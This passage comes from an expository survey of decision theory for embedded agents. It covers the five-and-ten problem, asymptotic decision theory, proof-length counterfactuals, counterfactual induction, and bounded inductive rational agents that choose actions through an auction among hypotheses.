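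The write-up proves only that if the agent learns each day's payoff by the next day, the inductor's estimate of what the true embedder returns for ADT approaches its estimate of the real payoff. It also disproves the original paper's claim that an agent that picks the best strategy for a known embedder does at least as well as every strategy on its list. In one counterexample, a predictor puts 1,000 dollars in whichever of two boxes the agent won't take. One box is also shiny, which the agent values at 10 dollars. The agent settles into taking each box about half the time, in a pattern the inductor can't predict. Always taking the plain box and always taking the shiny one each look worth just over 500 dollars, but the agent never gets the 1,000 dollars and averages about 5 dollars.

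These beliefs about the untaken box aren't spurious. On any given day, the other box did contain the money, and the agent can check this afterwards by computing what the embedder returns. So an agent can have accurate beliefs about untaken actions and still do badly if its opponent's prediction depends on how it decides.

The write-up tries to exclude such problems by considering only "regret-free" embedders, for which the agent never expects to do better by optimizing for a different embedder. It conjectures that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT does at least as well as an agent that optimizes for any single embedder that keeps passing the filter. The author couldn't prove this and suspected it was false.

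The suspicion comes from another game of chicken, where swerving gives 0.8, going straight gives 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash gives 0. Under one embedder, both drivers use the agent's strategy, so the best strategy is to swerve 90 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.81. The other embedder changes only the agent's move. ADT seems to use the first embedder 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. When it uses the second, both drivers go straight and crash, so ADT averages 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, although the expected payoff under each embedder is 0.81. This would refute the conjecture if both embedders were regret-free, but the author couldn't establish that for one of them.

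### Comparing the lengths of proofs

In the plain five-and-ten problem, an agent can avoid the spurious proof by searching short proofs first. According to one early conjecture, a short proof of "if ψ then φ" means that φ would happen if ψ were true.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* offers the universe in which action 1 yields 10 only if arithmetic is consistent as a counterexample to this conjecture. In that universe, a short proof shows that action 1 would yield 0. The proof works backward from the agent's action to the successful proof search that must have caused it. In causal reasoning, we cut an event off from its causes before we ask what it leads to, and the post argues that we don't yet have a good equivalent of this step for logic.

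*Counterfactual Induction* turns the idea about proof lengths into a variant of logical induction that is meant to avoid ratios of prices, which traders can change cheaply once the price of the condition is tiny. The post also argues that people don't reason with such ratios. To predict how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect pencil prices, we imagine the shortage and ask what happens to pencils, rather than dividing the probability of both events by the probability of the shortage.

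Let A be a set of assumptions, which may contradict one another. The post's first attempt at giving φ a value under A is

V(φ) = (length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ together) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A alone).

Here, a "contradiction" means a proof that ends in a contradiction. φ gets a low value if adding it to A makes the shortest such proof much shorter. In the five-and-ten problem, let A contain the two programs and the false assumption that the agent takes the 10. Suppose that refuting A requires following the agent's whole calculation, which takes a million symbols. If we add "the agent gets 0", we can use the universe program to derive a contradiction within 100 symbols. The value of "the agent gets 0" is then 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. So the belief about what happens if the agent takes the 10 can be sensible even though arithmetic refutes its premise.

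This depends on the payoff being much easier to compute than the agent's choice. If the payoff takes five million symbols to compute, adding "the agent gets 0" may not shorten the proof of a contradiction, and the ratio no longer rules that sentence out. An assumption with a very short refutation causes the same problem. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* finds that under its own version, no value can come close to 0 or 1 in that case. It suggests that this may be reasonable, since the length of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is what lets mathematicians say a good deal about what would follow if the theorem were false. But it also gives early set theory as a counterexample, because mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently in it before they noticed Russell's paradox, a short proof that the axioms contradict each other.

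The universe that depends on the consistency of arithmetic is also still a problem. If arithmetic is consistent, it can't refute "the agent takes action 1", so no contradiction follows from that assumption and the length of the shortest one counts as infinite. Adding "the agent gets 10" gives a finite contradiction, so the ratio for that sentence is 0. The agent would again be certain that the action isn't worth taking.

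The first definition also fails for sentences that have nothing to do with A. If neither φ nor "not φ" makes a contradiction easier to reach, both get the value 1, and their prices could then fluctuate forever without any trader being able to profit. *Counterfactual Induction* therefore uses a similar ratio only as an upper limit on the value, and adds four conditions:

- Sentences that are equivalent by "and", "or" and "not" alone, given A, have the same value.
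- The values of φ and "not φ" add up to 1.
- A itself has the value 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.

The last condition is modeled on proofs, since we can refute "φ or ψ" by refuting each part in turn. But there may be a shorter refutation of the whole, so the value of "φ or ψ" can be less than the sum of the values of φ and ψ, even if they exclude each other. In an ordinary probability distribution, the probability of "φ or ψ" would then equal the sum.

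For this reason, the market's prices can't always form a probability distribution. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and every combination of one, two or three events has the value one half. If the prices were ordinary probabilities, the four statements of the form "one of these three events happens" would together cost 3 dollars, since each event appears in three of them. A trader could sell one share of each for 3 dollars and owe only 4 × 0.5 = 2 dollars. The market needs a more general kind of price, which the post calls a valuation.

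The author was fairly sure that values meeting the upper limit and the first three conditions always exist, provided the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone doesn't make A contradictory. He or she couldn't show that the fourth condition is compatible with the rest. The post also gives no rule for choosing actions. Under its definition, beliefs about the 10 come from proofs about the 10, so experience of taking the 5 can't correct them.

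### Avoiding impossible worlds

Suppose a robot's source code is a program A, which outputs 5. If the robot imagines a world where A outputs 10, its reasoning eventually leads to a contradiction. Two further views are attempts to avoid imagining such a world.

Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken the 10. Before it chooses, the robot is unsure what it will do, and it can use if-then sentences to compare its options. After it has chosen, they are useless, because every if-then sentence about taking the other bill is true. Agents that search for proofs already work this way, so nonrealism alone doesn't stop the robot from proving that the 10 is worth nothing. The robot probably still needs the chicken rule, which makes it vulnerable to Troll Bridge.

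Nonrealism also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. An observer with a faster computer may know before the robot does that the robot will take the 5. The observer then can't use the if-then sentences about the 10 to show that the robot is making a mistake.

The other view lets the robot's source code vary with its policy. If the robot had taken the 10, it would have had a different program, B, and would have seen B when it inspected its code. The counterfactual therefore doesn't require any program to produce an output that it doesn't produce. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem shows only that program A takes the 5. A robot that imagines taking the 10 imagines running some other program, so the proof doesn't apply and the robot doesn't need the chicken rule.

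However, the robot must then imagine changes to the past. If its code were B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. What the robot sees when it reads its code also depends on what it will do afterwards, which conflicts with the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier actions.

One critic gave an admittedly rough argument that these changes could distort the robot's choice. Suppose the robot faces the five-and-ten problem every day and has almost always taken the 10. To evaluate the 5, it must imagine a program that would take the 5 after such a history. That program might, for example, have an exception that makes it take the 5 once ten days have passed and it has taken the 5 on at most a tenth of them. Worlds that produce such odd programs may differ from ours in other ways, and some may give enormous rewards. If the robot found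 such a world attractive enough, it would take the 5 to match that world's program. It could then never learn to take the 10 on more than about 90 percent of days.

A defender replied that keeping the source code fixed is stranger, because the robot must then imagine that a program that correctly maximizes money takes the 5. The defender found it easier to imagine that a robot taking the 5 wants something other than money, or doesn't maximize anything. The critic found the view more plausible after this reply but still expected the problem to arise. They couldn't settle the question because nobody had specified which alternative program the robot should imagine. That choice also matters for Troll Bridge, since a troll could punish an agent whose alternative program just contains a special case for crossing.

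The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | What stays fixed when the agent imagines another action | Does the agent test untaken actions? | What its supporters have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Information that reveals nothing about the action | Yes, through exploration planned in advance | A theorem with a sketched proof, which the author later found doesn't work as stated |
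| Its replacement, with a reflective oracle | The hidden state of the world | Yes, through forced exploration | The highest possible utility in one class of problems, apart from exploration |
| Altered copies of the agent | The universe program and the rest of the agent's code | No, it computes their results | No general theorem |
| Asymptotic decision theory | The embedder | Only if an embedder that fits the facts rates them highly | Estimates for the true embedder approach the real payoff; the original optimality theorem is false |
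| Counterfactual induction | The other assumptions, as far as short proofs reach | No, it relies on proofs about them | No proof that values meeting all its conditions always exist |
| Counterfactual nonrealism | Nothing, since there are no facts about untaken actions | Not required | Nothing beyond the results for agents that search for proofs |
| Policy-dependent source code | Not yet specified, but the source code can change | Not required | Nothing yet |

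## Can an agent learn to choose well without beliefs about untaken actions?

Most of these proposals still give the agent some belief about the actions it doesn't take. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, leave that belief out. They borrow competing traders from logical induction, but their traders bid for the right to choose the agent's action. The winner collects whatever the action yields, and no trader bets on what another action would have yielded.

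### Choices, estimates and promises

Each day the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The options can change from day to day and may depend on what the agent chose before. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compares this to someone putting five boxes with different descriptions on a table every day. The agent picks a box and sees only that box's reward. The theory doesn't define what reward the other boxes would have given.

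The agent also estimates the reward it will get from its choice. A hypothesis is an algorithm that likewise recommends an option and estimates the reward for taking it, but makes no prediction about options it doesn't recommend. Oesterheld's example is a room full of chess advisers, one of whom suggests a knight move and gives it a 60 percent chance of winning.

The theory evaluates an agent against a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all those that run within some time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two requirements.

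The first requirement is that the agent doesn't overestimate its reward in the long run. If we average the agent's estimate minus its reward over the first T days, the average must eventually stay below any given positive number as T grows. This requirement alone doesn't restrict the agent's choices, because an agent that estimates 0 every day meets it even if it always takes the worst option.

The second requirement concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent rejects a hypothesis on any day when this happens. It may reject a hypothesis a finite number of times for no reason. To reject it on infinitely many days, the agent must test it by taking the option it recommends, and the tests must discredit it. The hypothesis's record is

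record = sum over the test days of (reward − promise),

and on the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall towards minus infinity. For example, if a hypothesis recommends the 5-dollar bill and promises 8 dollars, every test lowers its record by 3 dollars, and the agent can go on rejecting it as long as it goes on testing it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent takes the 5 every day and estimates 5 dollars. Its estimates are exactly right, so it meets the first requirement. Suppose also that a hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises 10 dollars. The agent rejects this hypothesis every day, so the hypothesis's record must fall without limit. But the record stays at 0, because the agent either never takes the 10 or gets the promised 10 dollars when it does.

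The agent therefore fails the second requirement. A BRIA can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so its estimate must be 10 dollars on all but finitely many days. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, its average earnings must also approach 10 dollars a day, which requires taking the 10 dollars on all but a vanishing share of days.

### An auction for the right to choose

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses each day. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the day's reward.

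Every hypothesis also receives a daily allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i on day n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that keeps promising more than the agent expects can always accumulate enough for another test. But the combined daily allowance of all hypotheses shrinks towards 0.

In the example below, hypothesis 1 recommends the 5 and promises 5 dollars, and hypothesis 2 recommends the 10 and promises 10 dollars. Both start with 0 dollars, and the first tie goes to hypothesis 1. Amounts are in dollars and the highest possible reward is 10 dollars, so the allowances are ten times what the formula gives.

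| Day | Bid for the 5 | Bid for the 10 | Bill taken | Wealth of hypothesis 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.50 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.75 | 5 | 4.58 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.58 | 5 | 5.21 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.21 | 10 | 10.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10.92 |

On day 5, hypothesis 2 has saved enough to outbid hypothesis 1. It pays 5.21 dollars and collects 10. From day 6 on, it can afford to bid the full amount it promises, and the agent takes the 10 dollars every day and expects to receive 10.

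The allowances also limit how much the agent overestimates rewards. When a winning bid is higher than the reward, the hypothesis that made it loses the difference, which must come from an allowance or from earlier profits. The agent's total overestimation therefore can't exceed the total allowance. With the formula above, it averages at most about 12 cents a day over the first 1,000 days, and this daily limit keeps falling as more days pass.

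The agent adds hypotheses to the auction gradually, which keeps the calculation finite even when there are infinitely many of them. It then needs only slightly more computing time than the limit for the hypotheses. The same limit isn't enough if the agent keeps facing real choices on which its estimate is below the maximum. If it were enough, one of the hypotheses could run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent won't take and predict the highest possible reward for it. The agent would have to test this hypothesis but never would.

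### What a false belief can no longer do

In Garrabrant's example, the agent doesn't take the 10 because it believes the 10 will yield nothing. Such a belief can't stop the agent from taking the 10 in the auction, because the agent decides by comparing the bids for the 10 and the 5, and no hypothesis can lower another's bid by predicting that the 10 will yield nothing.

A wealthy hypothesis could still keep the agent choosing the 5 by outbidding everyone else, but it would lose money each time. Suppose it starts with 1,000 dollars, always bids the maximum of 10 dollars and wins every tie. It then pays 10 dollars a day for a reward of 5, so its money lasts about 200 days. Garrabrant's wealthy trader can keep the agent choosing the 5 forever because its bets are void.

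The correction depends on some hypothesis promising a high enough reward. If every hypothesis that recommended the 10 promised 4 dollars or less, none would promise more than the 5 dollars the agent expects, and the agent could take the 5 forever. A set that contains all efficient hypotheses avoids this, because it includes one that recommends the 10 and promises 10 dollars.

Some false beliefs also survive without doing harm. Once the agent has settled on taking the 10 dollars, a hypothesis that predicts 3 dollars for taking the 5 never wins an auction, so nothing corrects its prediction. But the agent has no reason to take the 5 anyway.

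### Why the hypotheses must make promises

A simpler method is to try different policies and follow the one that has earned the most reward. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can fail if the agent tests each policy on a different kind of day.

Suppose the agent chooses between rewards of 0.3 and 0.4 on poor days, and between 0.6 and 0.9 on rich days. One policy always takes the larger reward. The other takes the smallest reward above one half if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first policy only on poor days and the second only on rich days, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. The second looks better, although it would earn the same as the first on poor days and less on rich days.

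Promises solve this because they can change with the options. The first policy can promise 0.4 on poor days and 0.9 on rich ones, and both promises hold whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. Random testing would also make the comparison fair, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rational choice to require that the agent have a source of randomness its environment can't predict.

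### What the theorems guarantee

The argument about the 10-dollar bill works for any option with a guaranteed minimum reward that an efficient program can calculate. Suppose that on each day t, an efficient program can identify an option that yields at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and can calculate Lₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ in the limit. Their proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. The hypothesis's record can never fall below 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

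This theorem also implies that bookmakers can't exploit the agent in the long run. If the agent can refuse every bet and keep a certain amount each day, it will average at least that amount per day over time.

The theorem also applies when an option's value depends on whether the agent takes it. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a safe option pays 0.5. The other option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the facts and always took the better option would run into a contradiction. If it knew it would take the safe option, the other option would be worth 1, so it would take that one instead, which would make it worth 0. A BRIA only has to consider the rewards it gets. When the agent takes the safe option it always gets 0.5, and when it takes the other it always gets 0, so it learns to take the safe option on all but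 a vanishing share of days.

A second theorem covers options whose payoffs look random. Suppose one option on day t pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and the other pays a known amount x. Ordinary decision theory requires the agent to compute the digit, which soon becomes impossible. If no program with the agent's computing power can predict the digits better than chance, a BRIA learns to choose the first option when x is below 0.5 and the second when x is above 0.5.

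To see why, suppose a hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The agent can't choose test days on which the digit is unusually likely to be 0, so the tests pay 0.5 on average. Each test raises the hypothesis's record by 0.01 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. In the theorem, a series is random-looking if no sufficiently fast program can pick out an infinite set of days whose average payoff differs from the expected one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for options whose payoffs are truly random and independent, with averages that an efficient program can calculate.

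### Newcomb's problem and regret

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the usual amounts in Newcomb's problem, $1,000 for the smaller sum and $1 million for the larger. If the predictor is always right, the agent gets $1 million every time it leaves the smaller sum. The theorem on guaranteed payoffs therefore implies that a BRIA learns to leave the smaller sum.

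If the predictor instead has a random 1% chance of error, whatever the agent does, leaving the smaller sum pays $990,000 on average and taking it pays $11,000 on average. The theorem on random payoffs then gives the same result.

Oesterheld and colleagues write that BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory on such problems without having to calculate conditional expectations. To their knowledge, decision theorists have never given a formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities that an evidential agent needs here.

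The agent can still do badly if it can calculate the prediction before it chooses. In Garrabrant's problem with the bonus, the agent gets the bill it takes plus 100 times the predicted probability p that it will take the 5. Suppose an efficient hypothesis can compute p in time, recommends the 10 and promises 10 + 100p. Taking the 10 always pays this amount and taking the 5 pays 5 less, so the theorem on guaranteed payoffs implies that the agent takes the 10 on almost all days. Once the predictor learns this, the agent earns about 10, although an agent that always took the 5 would earn about 105.

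The theory differs here from regret minimization, a common standard for learning agents. An agent's regret is the amount by which it did worse than the best of its advisers would have done, holding fixed the reward in each box. In Oesterheld's example from the interview with Filan, the environment puts 1 million dollars in each of two boxes for every percentage point of probability that the agent takes the left one, then adds 1 dollar to the right box. An agent that always takes the left box gets 100 million dollars but has a regret of 1 dollar. An agent that always takes the right box gets 1 dollar and has no regret. Minimizing regret therefore means taking the right box, whereas a BRIA that doesn't randomize learns to take the left one.

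Even without the extra dollar, regret would be a poor guide. The boxes would then always hold equal amounts, so an agent would have no regret whichever box it took, even though it would be much better off taking the left one.

### Games between two learning agents

When two BRIAs play the same game every day, each is part of the other's environment. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in the limit each gets at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a fixed move whatever the other player does. They also prove that the two agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than its maximin payoff.

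In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2, while defecting guarantees a player at least 1. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate most of the time and earn almost 2 each. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, regret minimizers necessarily end up defecting in this game. The BRIAs' cooperation doesn't rely on the usual threat of punishment in later rounds, because a BRIA considers only the current round's reward.

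The proof relies on controlling how hypotheses are tested. Suppose both agents estimate their reward at 1.5 and cooperate on 90 percent of days, which earns them an average of at least 1.8. They test hypotheses on the remaining days, which are chosen so that no hypothesis can predict them. When one agent tests a hypothesis that predicts a reward above 1.5, the other defects, so the reward is at most 1. Each such test lowers the hypothesis's record by at least 0.5, which justifies rejecting it.

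A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 fails all its tests, even though defecting on an ordinary day would have earned 3 because the other player would have cooperated. The agent therefore misjudges an action it rarely takes, and in this case the mistake helps both players. The mistake is possible because the payoff for defecting is different on test days, whereas the value of the bills in the five-and-ten problem can't differ in this way.

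The theorem shows what two BRIAs can learn but doesn't predict that they will cooperate. They could also settle on defecting nearly all the time and earn slightly more than 1 each. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of the agents' moves converge to a Nash equilibrium or to a correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared signal.

### The price of learning this way

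All these guarantees hold only in the limit, so a BRIA may behave in any way for the first million days. In the five-and-ten example, the agent tried the 10 as early as day 5 because the hypothesis that recommended it was second on the list. With the same allowance formula and no other hypotheses, the agent would first try the 10 on day 52 if that hypothesis were third, and on day 1,675 if it were fourth. If the hypothesis were tenth, it would need more than 10²¹ days to save 5 dollars. Other allowance formulas would give different numbers, but with infinitely many hypotheses and a limited allowance, most hypotheses have to wait a long time to be tested.

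Testing is also a form of exploration, even though it needs no randomness. Suppose rewards can be as high as 20 dollars, and hypothesis 3 recommends burning both bills and promises 20 dollars. The agent otherwise takes the 10 and expects 10 dollars. Each time hypothesis 3 has saved a little more than 10 dollars, it wins the auction and the agent burns the bills. With the formula above, this happens on about days 52, 4,600 and 420,000. The tests never stop, but their average cost shrinks towards 0. Even one test would be unacceptable if the option were fatal.

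Oesterheld describes to Filan a blue box that gives a high reward today but lowers the agent's rewards for the next 1,000 days. In the basic version of the theory, the agent should still take the box, because only today's reward counts.

A BRIA also gives up information that an inductor tries to provide. Its records show how well the hypotheses delivered their promised rewards on the days when the agent tested them, but don't determine what reward another option would have given on a particular day. The theory doesn't explain why the agent avoided an option or what it lost by doing so. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger requirement could give the agent coherent beliefs like those of a logical inductor. They also conjecture that a logical inductor combined with pseudo-random choices could be used to construct a BRIA.

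### Longer plans and questions without a deadline

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a similar auction for problems in which today's action affects tomorrow's rewards. The winner pays its bid to the previous day's winner instead of to the agent. Suppose flipping a switch today earns nothing but lets the agent earn 10 dollars by opening a door tomorrow. In the original auction, a hypothesis that recommended the switch would collect nothing. In the new one, a hypothesis that recommends opening the door might bid 9 dollars tomorrow. That money would go to the hypothesis that recommended the switch, which could therefore afford to bid up to 9 dollars today.

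At equilibrium, this gives each bidder a reason to bid the total reward it expects from that point on, including rewards that later bidders will collect. The auction could therefore keep bidders from considering only immediate reward, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh only propose it and don't prove that the guarantees for BRIAs still hold.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) points out that the logical questions in the BRIA examples are all answered by a fixed time, because the agent must receive its reward. A question about a digit of π meets this condition, but the claim that a certain program runs forever doesn't, because if it is true, it may never be confirmed and the agent may never receive its reward.

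One proposal is to trade shares in a game between a player who tries to verify the claim and one who tries to refute it. If the claim is that something holds for every number, the refuting player picks a finite set of numbers, and the share pays according to whether the claim holds for those numbers. Once the players have made their moves, traders are paid by a definite date, but the price of a share no longer has to match a trader's probability that the original claim is true.
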